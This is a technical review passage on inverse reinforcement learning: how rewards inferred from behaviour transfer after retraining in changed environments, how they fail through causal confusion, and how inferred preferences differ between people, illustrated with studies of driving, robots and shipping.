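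An analyst could mistake such beliefs for preferences, as with the commuter who overestimates jams, but known payments prevent this. Suppose an experimenter uses bag A one time in three and bag B otherwise. Two-thirds of the balls in A are red, and half of those in B are. The experimenter draws six balls, replacing each one, and four are red. The subject earns £1 for naming the right bag. Bayes' rule gives bag B a probability of 59%, but the subject says A because four reds in six matches the proportion in A. An analyst who didn't know the payments and assumed correct beliefs and no mistakes would have to conclude that the subject values being right about A at least 42% more than being right about B. An analyst who knows that a correct answer pays £1 for either bag has reason to attribute the choice to the subject's belief instead.

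Professional tennis is a more natural setting, where expert players have strong incentives. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether servers aim to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right or at the body. They used records from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers log matches shot by shot, and had enough data for 94 combinations of server, receiver and court surface. They assumed the reward was 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it.

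The researchers first estimated how often each kind of serve lands in and how often the server then wins the point, given the score and the directions of the last two first serves. They used these estimates to calculate the best strategy and compared it with what the players did. The best strategy won significantly more often in all 94 combinations. It would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%.

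Gains this large can come from small errors, because the scoring system magnifies them. A player who wins half of all points wins half of their service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games. The figures also assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, which a real opponent eventually would. Anderson and colleagues therefore don't recommend the calculated strategy to players. They designed less predictable strategies, which still beat the players' own.

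To find out where the errors come from, they fitted three behavioural models, in which the server tries to win the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Each model let the server's beliefs about the chances of success differ from the estimated chances. The model in which the server tries to win the point usually fitted best. Given the beliefs inferred with that model, the players' choices were nearly optimal, and looking further ahead would have gained them almost nothing. The players seem to plan well enough but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths.

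Other researchers have found tennis players much closer to optimal. When a server mixes directions optimally against an optimal receiver, every direction should win equally often, since otherwise the server would gain by using the better one more. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit this theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to a more sensitive test. Earlier work compared left with right over many points, whereas they added serves to the body and allowed each direction's success to depend on the previous serves. If serving left works better than serving right after one sequence and worse after another, the two can have equal average win rates even though the server could win more points in both situations.

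An analyst who didn't know the player's goal and assumed correct beliefs would have concluded that the player preferred the less successful serves. For reward inference, this matters more than the disagreement. Anderson and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that the player cares only about winning. Rawat and Rust consider that assumption reasonable in tennis, and it probably is for elite professionals during a match, although a player with a sore shoulder would serve differently for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

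## Experiments that reuse a learned reward in a changed environment

Reward functions are appealing largely because people can reuse them where nobody has recorded any behaviour. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a road network. With 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each, a policy for reaching one destination takes 4,000 numbers, and policies for every destination take 4 million. A reward function takes only 4,000, and a computer can use it to plan a route between any two junctions.

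### The retraining test

If researchers know the true reward, they can check whether a learned one works this way with a *retraining test*:

1. Learn a reward function from behaviour that the true reward produced.
2. Freeze the learned reward, so that further training can't change it.
3. Train a new policy on it from a random start, in the same environment or in one with altered dynamics.
4. Score the new policy by the true reward, and compare it with a policy trained on the true reward, in case the training method is at fault.

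McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that earlier work mostly evaluated the policy trained alongside the reward. That policy can behave well even if the finished reward is useless for training another policy.

Sapora and colleagues trace the problem to how modern IRL methods save time. Early methods replanned after every correction to the reward, so each candidate reward had to produce good behaviour from scratch. Modern methods instead alternate between small changes to the reward and to the policy. The policy therefore learns from a long series of rewards, and the last one only has to correct the mistakes of a nearly finished policy.

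Suppose a car in training starts by driving down farm tracks. An early version of the reward penalises this, and the car stops. Later versions receive no new data about farm tracks, so the rewards the network assigns to them can drift. The finished car avoids farm tracks and scores well. A new car trained on the final reward starts by driving at random, soon turns down a farm track, and gets whatever reward the network now gives.

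One failure of this kind occurred in Gleave and colleagues' maze, where policies scored about −5 during IRL and about −30 after retraining. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) reports another with a simulated robot arm. The arm had a known task, such as reaching past a wall, and also had to move its hand at a certain speed, a rule the program had to learn from 60,000 demonstrations. The policy trained during adversarial IRL kept to the speed, but a new policy trained on the learned reward did not, even with the same task and target.

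The learned values had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true ones. The low correlation alone is weak evidence that the learned reward is wrong, since shaping can change every value without changing which policy is best. Shaping can also affect how easily a new policy learns, so a failed retraining test doesn't prove that a reward ranks policies wrongly. If the shaping potential cancels out the future value of each state, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and training is easy. With other potentials, training may depend on finding a reward many steps away. Sapora and colleagues note that standard IRL cannot favour the rewards that are easier to train on, because behaviour is the same under all of them.

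### Adversarial IRL and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed adversarial IRL to learn rewards that still work after the dynamics change. It trains a policy and a second network, the *discriminator*, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the expert rather than from the policy:

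D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function of the move and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking it. The policy earns more for moves that resemble the expert's. When the two become indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than 1/2 for every move. D equals 1/2 only if exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f has become the logarithm of the expert's policy. This is the log-policy reward from the left-or-right example, which goes wrong when A and B swap places.

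Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward part and a shaping part:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward part, g, depends only on the current state, so it cannot reward an action for the state it led to before the environment changed. The potential, h, has to account for the value of reaching that state.

In the version where B gives 0.1 per step, f is −0.34 for going right, −1.24 for going left and 0 for staying put. The split produces these values if g is 0.1 in B and 0 elsewhere, and h is 1 in B, 0 in A and 1.24 at the start. For example, the sum for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.24 = −0.34. The analyst then discards h and keeps g. If the destinations swap, a new policy trained on g usually goes left to reach B, as the person would.

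Fu and colleagues proved that a fully trained g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has one certain outcome, and chains of links connect all the states, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem on rewards that ignore the action. They also proved that when outcomes are uncertain, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy in a linked environment has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. Cao and colleagues found these conditions, as stated, imprecise. The left-or-right example doesn't fully meet them because nobody returns to the start, but no choice depends on the reward there.

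*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the method in two changed environments. In a small maze, the researchers moved a wall so that the route to the goal went round the right side instead of the left. They also trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For comparison, they included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also trains a policy against a discriminator but returns only the policy. The table gives the paper's average scores over five runs; higher is better.

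| What the researchers carried over | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Adversarial IRL reward that depends on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Adversarial IRL reward that depends only on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, training on the state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true one. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, while the GAIL policy didn't move it forwards at all. The ant experiment is the method's best-known success, but the state-only reward achieved only 41% of the true reward's score there.

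The comparison with GAIL is a little unfair, since the GAIL ant had to use a policy trained for four working legs, while the others could learn to walk again. The second row is a better control, because those ants also retrained, using a reward learned by the same method, and failed. The improvement came from making the reward depend only on the state.

On the ordinary ant, GAIL scored 1,359, adversarial IRL 1,239 and its state-only version 1,089. Testing only in the original environment would therefore have favored GAIL, which transferred worst.

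But the restriction lowered performance on another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, where the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions. McKinney and colleagues describe the true reward for this robot as its forward speed minus a penalty for forceful actions, which a function of the state alone can't represent. People's rewards often depend on actions too. Someone who dislikes effort, for example, may care how they reach a place as well as whether they get there.

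*f-IRL* (2020) ran adversarial IRL on the same disabled ant and could not reproduce the published score, although its own method did get the ant to crawl. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how recovery of the reward depends on the environment and on the algorithm that trains the policy. It proposes training the policy with one algorithm while learning the reward and with another when retraining. The theorem does not account for the choice of algorithm, because it assumes that training has already reached the optimum.

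### New bodies, new tasks and longer training

Sapora and colleagues found that a standard method could fail even in an unchanged environment. When they retrained a simulated ant on the reward the method had learned, the ant ended with a negative score, and three other robots levelled off well below the expert. The method was based on GAIL, whose discriminator tends towards 1/2 everywhere and so isn't meant to serve as a reward. But Glazer and colleagues' arm failed in the same way with adversarial IRL, which is meant to learn a reward.

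Sapora and colleagues changed the method so that its rewards could train new policies (a later section covers such remedies), then altered the environment in two tests. In the first, the robot took a random action 5% of the time. In the second, they made ten variants of each robot with random limb lengths and joint ranges. Policies retrained on the learned reward did better in both tests than direct copies of the expert's behaviour, and the copies' performance fell most in the second test.

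*BC-IRL* (2023) instead varies the goals and starting positions, and compares reusing only the learned reward with reusing both the reward and the old policy. Reusing both gave slightly better results for the hardest set of new starting positions and otherwise made little difference.

A learned reward can transfer to new versions of one task and still fail on a different task. Glazer and colleagues learned the speed rule from demonstrations of one task with five targets, such as five positions of a drawer. New arms trained on this rule moved at 82–93% of the correct speed when only the target was new, but at 20–50% when the task was new. In a separate experiment, an arm trained without any speed rule reached about 40%, so the learned rule may have contributed nothing on new tasks.

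The true rule was the same for every task, so the learned rule must have included something specific to the task in the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because speed depends on two successive positions, not on the current state alone. When the demonstrations came from six tasks, new arms reached 86% of the correct speed on a task outside the training set, and the learned rule's correlation with the true rule rose to 0.88. This agrees with the theorems that support observing behaviour in very different environments.

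Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, avoid the fading discriminator by training it to tell successful attempts from failed ones. The difference between an expert and a learner disappears as the learner improves, but the difference between success and failure doesn't. They divide a task such as opening a cabinet door into stages, and the reward in stage k is

k + ⅓ tanh(output of the discriminator for that stage).

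Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every state in a later stage has a higher reward than any state in an earlier one. Simulated robots reused these rewards to pick up objects, open cabinets and turn taps, in more than 1,000 variants of these tasks. On some tasks, the rewards worked about as well as rewards engineers wrote by hand. This is good evidence that a reward can be reused, but weak evidence about IRL, because the programmer supplied a test for success and the method didn't have to infer what anyone wanted.

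*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that also starts with partial information, an imperfect hand-written reward, and learns a correction from feedback. The researchers froze the repaired rewards, trained new policies from different random starts, and continued training for longer than before. Most of the rewards still worked. In a simulation of glucose monitoring, however, the policy became worse with much longer training, and the researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is practical for engineers, but a reward that works only for a certain amount of training does not fully describe what someone wants.

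### Rewards that follow chance regularities

A learned reward can also fail because it depends on something that merely accompanied the real cause of reward in the training data. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, showed that this happens even with better data than any IRL analyst has. They trained a neural network by direct regression to predict the true reward for each move an expert made, instead of inferring the reward from demonstrations or preference comparisons. Errors here therefore can't come from a wrong behavioural model.

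In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. A network predicted this reward accurately, but tests with artificial images showed that it had learned to predict about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. The two rules agree as long as the only way to make the block disappear is to stand on it. The network predicted about 1 when the researchers deleted the block, although the agent had not reached it, and about 0 when they added a second block and the agent stood on the first.

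The wrong rule still produced good behaviour in a new environment with two goals. The learned reward was slightly negative when both goal blocks were visible and rose to about 0 when the agent covered one. Covering a block was therefore still the best action, and policies trained on the learned and true rewards scored almost the same. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and receive no true reward.

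In the submarine game Seaquest, the network relied on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, so the network tracked the ball instead. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but it could still train a policy.

| Game | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
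|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |

In Seaquest, the learned reward gave 41% of the true reward's result when the score was visible and 58% when it was hidden. Inspecting which parts of the screen a reward depends on can therefore reveal a strange rule without showing whether that rule will do harm. In both games, most of the shortfall was already present before the screen was changed.

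In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the harm was severe. *Causal confusion* is their term for a reward that depends on something correlated with the true cause. They generated preference comparisons from known rewards for three simulated robot tasks, trained a network on about 52,000 of them, and trained policies on the learned reward.

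| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward for reaching, and the successful one scored only 3.4, so poor policy training did not cause the failure.

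In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. A reward for getting closer to the mouth and a reward for moving towards the back of the head agree along that path and differ only past the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good attempts had slightly more arm movement on average, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The robot folded its arm and spun very fast, which made the bonus large.

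Tien and colleagues then found that removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policies in the reaching task. Noise in the comparisons made policies much worse, even though the learned rewards remained highly accurate on unseen comparisons. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Hiding the food from the network that learned the feeding reward cut success from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the network needed this information to learn the reward even though the robot could do the task without it.

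This last result is a warning for anyone who infers rewards from human behaviour, because people usually care about things the analyst hasn't recorded. Other parts of the study apply less directly to IRL, because Tien and colleagues learned each reward from a fixed set of data, whereas adversarial IRL keeps updating the reward as the policy changes. If that policy started spinning its arm, the discriminator would distinguish this from the expert's behaviour and lower the reward for it. This protection ends when the analyst freezes the reward, and a new environment can then contain ways of earning reward that the first policy never encountered.

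### When a better policy leaves a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues also used artificial preference comparisons, but collected them in rounds from a policy that improved as the reward did. They varied how long this policy trained between rounds while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. With the half-cheetah, longer training improved the original policy but produced a reward that was worse at training new policies, so testing only the original policy would have made longer training look beneficial.

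They hypothesize that a better policy produces less varied data. With 8 million training steps, nearly all the comparisons were between two stretches of good running. With 1 million, the data also included the bad and mediocre running that a new policy does at first. The effect didn't appear in a small grid world. There, more training eventually increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one, but new policies performed just as well.

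A second grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with rewards for staying in the inner one. The original policy seldom went to the outer room, so there was little data about it, and the network sometimes gave high rewards to squares there. Some new policies went to those squares and scored almost nothing, while others did better than the original. Averaging five learned rewards removed the failures but barely affected the original policy's score, so only retraining could show the difference between a single learned reward and the average.

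Expert demonstrations also lack variety, usually to a greater degree. A skilled driver makes few bad turns, so a record of their driving provides little evidence of how bad each one would be.

### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) gave a general explanation for these failures. They measured a learned reward's error as its average difference from the true reward over the data, and asked how much regret could result from optimising a policy for it. If the data cover every possible move, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are sets of data for which some reward function has an error no larger than that and still leads to high regret.

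Suppose the true reward is −1 for the motorway and −10 for a farm track, and one in 1,000 trips in the data uses the track. A learned reward is correct for the motorway but gives the track +5. Its average error is only 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.015, but a car trained on it takes the track every day and loses 9 each time compared with taking the motorway. The average error is small because it weights each road by how often it appears in the data, while the regret depends on the road the new policy chooses.

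To rule out this mistake, the average error would have to be below 0.009, because the track's reward must be wrong by at least 9 before it exceeds the motorway's. If the track appeared only once in a million trips, the average error would have to be below 0.000009. The accuracy an analyst needs therefore depends on the rarest bad option, and a large environment may contain many rare bad options.

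Fluri and colleagues proved that penalising the new policy for straying from familiar behaviour doesn't remove the problem in general. Developers often use such a penalty when they train language models on preference comparisons. Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the training data and got even worse results, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the network that estimated the penalty.

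The theorem assumes that someone has measured the learned reward's error against the true reward. For a real commuter, an analyst can only check how well the learned reward predicts the commuter's choices, and most of those choices involve roads the commuter already likes.

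## How much inferred rewards differ between people

Most of the tests so far involved one demonstrator, or several who shared a true reward. Records of real behaviour usually come from many people, so the analyst has to fit either one reward function to all of them or a separate one to each. A shared function can be wrong for everyone, but separate functions each rest on much less data, and the analyst may mistake the effects of luck, skill or heavy traffic for *preference heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between people in what they value.

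### What pooling does to a reward

Suppose two people repeatedly choose between an option and an alternative worth 0, with a noise scale of 1. One values the option at 1 and takes it 73.1% of the time, and the other values it at 5 and takes it 99.3% of the time. An analyst who pools their choices finds that they took the option 86.2% of the time and infers a value of ln(0.862 ÷ 0.138) = 1.83, although the average of the two values is 3. The stronger preference has little effect on the pooled data because a person who values the option at 1 already takes it most of the time, so raising the value to 5 adds only 26 percentage points.

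The pooled reward fits the total number of choices perfectly, so its error shows only when conditions change, for example if a new fee lowers the option's value by 2.5 for both people.

| | Takes the option without the fee | Takes the option with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Person who values it at 1 | 73% | 18% |
| Person who values it at 5 | 99% | 92% |
| Both people together | 86% | 55% |
| Prediction from the pooled reward of 1.83 | 86% | 34% |
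| Prediction from the average reward of 3 | 95% | 62% |

Neither single number gives the correct effect of the fee. The result is worse when the two people have opposite tastes. If they value the option at 2 and −2, they take it 88.1% and 11.9% of the time, and the pooled reward is exactly 0, which matches neither person's value.

An analyst can detect the split in preferences from repeated choices if they know which choices came from the same person. An indifferent person makes the same choice on two occasions half the time, while a person with a value of 2 or −2 does so 79% of the time.

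### Hidden context in preference comparisons

Pooled preference comparisons have the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, including who made each judgement. They proved that when there is hidden context, the standard method of learning a reward from comparisons ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others.

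When every pair is compared equally often, the standard method ranks options by how many comparisons they win. It assumes that A beats B with a probability given by the softmax of their two rewards. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and an option has more predicted wins than another only if its reward is higher.

Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, and C averages 20%. The learned reward therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If the questionnaire had left out C, A would have come first. B might be a good compromise, but that depends on how strongly each group feels, which comparisons without mistakes don't show.

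Siththaranjan and colleagues responded with *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a spread of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. Developers can take a wide spread as a warning that people may have judged the option by different standards. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that the method mainly detects hidden context and doesn't construct a policy for each new user.

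Kalra and colleagues built a method for that purpose. It finds a few directions along which the judges' preferences vary, then estimates how much weight a new user gives each one from their answers to a few questions. They tested it on simulated users who each cared about one objective, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that each reward predicted correctly.

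| Task | One pooled reward | Personal rewards, judges identified in the data | Personal rewards, judges anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70.2% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching for targets | 54.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Humanoid robot | 76.3% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen robot, two possible tasks | 50.0% | 100.0% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen robot, four possible tasks | 55.3% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

In the kitchen with two tasks, the pooled reward predicted no better than chance, much as in the example with values of 2 and −2. But good predictions didn't always lead to good behaviour. Robots trained on the anonymous method's rewards completed the user's preferred task only 33% of the time, compared with 27% for the pooled reward and 83% when the data identified the judges. These users were designed to disagree, so the results show how much pooling can hurt performance, but not how much real people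 disagree.

### Stability over time

If an inferred difference between two people is real, it should reappear in fresh data. Suppose commuters take the motorway about 80% of the time, and their true preferences for it vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. An analyst fits each commuter twice, using a different 100 days each time. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, so the expected correlation between the two sets of estimates is

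0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8.

With only ten days in each set, the standard error is 0.79 and the correlation falls to 0.29, although the commuters differ as much as before. A low correlation can therefore mean that people are alike or that the records are too short.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case from a study in which people judged AI systems' responses. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and used each half to estimate how much weight the participant gave to features of the responses. The estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.021 on average. By the formula above, the errors would have about 47 times the variance of the real differences. However, an analysis of all the participants together found stable differences between them, and the researchers explain that their design would produce low correlations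 even when such differences exist. A developer could therefore know that users differ without knowing how any particular user differs from the others.

Participants' stated reasons were much more repeatable than the weights, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. But they can't replace the weights, because they were only weakly related to the measured differences between responses.

People can also keep roughly the same ranking relative to one another when everyone's values shift. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) compared two versions of a task that tests how people adapt when the better option changes. The weights measured how strongly a recent win influenced the next choice, so they describe learning rather than reward. They correlated at 0.58 to 0.65 between the two versions, in groups of 48 and 42 people, but the order of the versions shifted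 the weight on the latest win by 0.39. If rewards behave similarly, a driver who cares more than most about saving time may still do so in another city, but the toll they would accept to save a minute may differ.

### Skill and circumstance

A stable difference between people's inferred rewards may not reflect a difference in their preferences. For instance, a person who always plans badly will make the same odd choices every week. A steady gap in the inferred weights may also reflect a difference in the ratio of reward to noise, because one person chooses more carefully than another.

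Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, looked for individual differences in how far ahead people plan. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward and several policies optimized for it over different numbers of steps, then estimates which policies best match a person's choices in each situation. It predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' held-out actions, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL, and 71.8% of drivers', compared with 62.9%.

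The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, so the better predictions did not require inferring completely different preferences. An analyst who allowed only the reward to vary might have mistaken a pedestrian's short-sightedness for indifference to being hit.

More anxious pedestrians varied their planning depth less, with a correlation of −0.295. This weakened to −0.225 and lost statistical significance once Kim and colleagues controlled for task score, so skill may explain part of the link. On the highway, the estimated change in a person's planning depth near another car was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model on the same data, with values of 0.17 to 0.28. Because this instability comes from the algorithm, researchers should refit the model several times before comparing individuals.

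Circumstances are harder to rule out as an explanation, because people usually face different ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, warns that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than the congestion or opportunities of a particular city. For example, the rewards inferred for two commuters with identical tastes can be very different if one of them lives beside the motorway.

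Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, had 50 people drive the same four simulated routes, two of the routes eight times and the other two twice. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity in driving style was 0.941 between trips by the same driver and 0.681 between trips by different drivers. This is strong evidence that people have stable driving styles, but the gap is partly due to the researchers choosing the ten measures of style that varied most between drivers.

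People can also differ in driving style without differing in reward. Someone who brakes late may enjoy it, or may have slow reactions. When Dong and colleagues trained driving models to reproduce individual styles, IRL had the lowest similarity of the five methods they compared, at 0.659. Copying the driver's actions reached 0.681, and their own method, which adjusts the model to match the style measures, reached 0.706. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 drivers in 20 simulated scenarios and produced policies that people could recognise as each driver's own style, without inferring what the drivers wanted.

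*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted personal rewards to individual drivers in recordings of American highway traffic. These rewards reproduced the drivers' paths almost as closely in testing as in training. However, the recordings follow each driver along only one short stretch of road. If a driver sped because they were late for work, the fitted reward would make this look like a lasting preference for speed, and testing on the held-out part of the same trip would not reveal the error.

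A better test of a personal reward uses a different trip, and preferably a different car. *DriveDNA* (2026), a data set for identifying drivers by their style, includes such tests. In one, a model gets examples from some drives by a driver it has never seen before and has to recognise that driver in other drives. Other tests compare different drivers in the same model of car, follow one driver from car to car, or match the driving conditions. The researchers also measure how accurately the vehicle or the conditions can be predicted from what the model has learned about the driver. If the predictions are accurate, some of the apparent personal style comes from the car or the conditions.

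### Clustering people by intention

An analyst with little data on each person can look for a few types of people instead. In 2011, Babes-Vroman and colleagues proposed clustering demonstrations by the intention behind them, using an algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM). It starts with a guess at each type's reward and alternates between two steps:

1. *Assign the demonstrations.* Calculate the probability that each demonstration came from each type, given the current rewards.
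2. *Refit the rewards.* Run IRL once for each type, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.

Suppose the current guess is that half of all commuters take the motorway 80% of the time and the rest take it 20% of the time. A single motorway trip then has an 80% chance of coming from someone in the first group. If one commuter makes seven motorway trips and three back-road trips, the chance that they belong to the first group is 99.6%, because the four extra motorway trips favour that group by 4⁴, or 256, to 1. Clustering therefore works much better when the analyst can link several trips to the same commuter.

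*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to people who have different preferences but obey the same constraints, such as cautious and aggressive drivers who share the same lanes. Its method, MOCI, uses EM to learn each type's weights. MOCI also finds places that no demonstrator visited, and treats one as forbidden if doing so makes everyone's behaviour sufficiently more probable.

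In a test on a small simulated grid, MOCI was given ten routes from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. It identified both preferences and the water that neither walker could cross. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had gone there. Similarly, if every driver in a data set avoids a street, the street may be closed, or it may just not be on the way to any of their destinations.

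Allowing for two types hardly improved the fit. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood per route was −203.699 with two types and −203.732 with one. The improvement was consistent, but it totals only 0.66 over 20 routes, which makes the data about twice as probable. Because the two walkers had different reward functions, a negligible gain in fit is weak evidence that people's rewards are alike.

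MOCI also requires the analyst to choose the number of types in advance. If the number is too low, it groups different kinds of people into one type with a distorted reward, and if the number is too high, it splits one kind of person into several types.

Grouping people into types may be too crude for some purposes. Dong and colleagues adapted driving models to groups of aggressive, normal or conservative drivers, and these models' similarity to individual drivers was at most 0.617. Models adapted to each person's own trips scored 0.680. But a model with no personalisation scored 0.665, so something other than coarse grouping must have lowered the group models' scores.

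### Sharing strength across people

Hierarchical models estimate a reward for each person without sorting people into types or fitting each person separately. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a Bayesian version for IRL in 2011. The analyst assumes that everyone's reward comes from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rewards together. A person's estimated reward depends mostly on their own behaviour when their record is long, and more on other people's behaviour when it is short.

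Suppose the motorway's advantage averages 1 across commuters, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight on a commuter's own estimate is then 0.8 with 100 days of data and 0.29 with ten, calculated with the same ratio as in the stability example.

| Commuter's record | Estimate from that record alone | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 motorway days in 100 | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| 8 motorway days in 10 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
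| 3 motorway days in 10 | −0.85 | 0.47 |

The estimates for the first two commuters differ because ten days of choices are easier to attribute to chance. The hierarchical estimate is usually more accurate on average, but it can be unfair to unusual people. The last commuter took the back road on seven days out of ten, yet a car using this estimate would still choose the motorway. If that commuter really prefers the back road, the car will choose the wrong route until it has more data. A distribution that allows for a distinct minority would help, provided the analyst knows to look for one.

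### Personal models need a fair rival

A personal model is often more flexible than the shared model it is compared with, and that flexibility alone can improve its predictions. In *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks*, Mai, Gao and Cats (2025) used survey data on whether drivers would accept ride requests. They trained neural networks to generate a set of weights from each driver's profile and the details of the request.

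| Model | Correct predictions | Ranking of rejections against acceptances (0.5 is chance) | Average error in stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everyone | 78.6% | 0.633 | 0.180 |
| Boosted decision trees | 79.4% | 0.745 | 0.100 |
| Personalised weights | 80.2% | 0.720 | 0.034 |

Boosted decision trees have no personal weights, but they can let one factor change the effect of another. They account for half of the small gain in accuracy and rank the answers better than the personalised model does. The clearest advantage of the personalised weights is more trustworthy probabilities. Mai and colleagues split the data at random and don't report keeping each driver's answers together, so the results don't establish how well the model would work for new drivers.

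Differences in people's circumstances can easily be mistaken for differences in their preferences. In one example, two drivers declined the same request, with a fare of 8, a pickup 15 minutes away and a 30-minute delay. According to the model, the 20-year-old was more sensitive to the fare than the 40-year-old. However, the younger driver had earned only 50 so far, while the older one had earned 450 against an expected 250 and may have declined because that was enough money for the day.

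Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, made a fairer comparison. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, and tested each model on 41 vessels absent from the training data. The personal model could use three of each vessel's voyages to infer a summary of its habits. The table gives each model's average log-likelihood per decision, where higher is better.

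| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Random choice among possible moves | −1.90 |
| Shared reward, weighted sum of features | −1.76 |
| Shared reward, neural network | −1.49 |
| The same neural network with a summary of each vessel | −1.62 |

The vessel-specific model predicted better than the weighted sum because it was more flexible. The shared neural network predicted better still without the vessel summary, so the vessel-specific model's gain over the weighted sum is not evidence that ships have their own preferences.

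The identity of the vessel explained about a third of the variation in measures of behaviour, but most of the apparent differences between ships came from their routes, because particular ships tend to sail particular routes. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues took 82 routes with at least three voyages each and subtracted each route's average. The F-ratio, which compares variation between vessels with variation within them, then fell from 1.03 to 0.23. For speed alone, it fell from 3.66 to 0.44. Sea ice probably explained some of the remaining differences.

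They also checked that the vessel summary hadn't failed to train. Changing it altered the reward 60% as much as changing the situation and action did. But a simple model could recover much of the recorded information about the vessel from the summary (R² = 0.63), so the summary largely repeated information the shared reward already had. They recommend measuring the differences between demonstrators, adjusting for route and conditions, and adding personal terms only if substantial differences remain.

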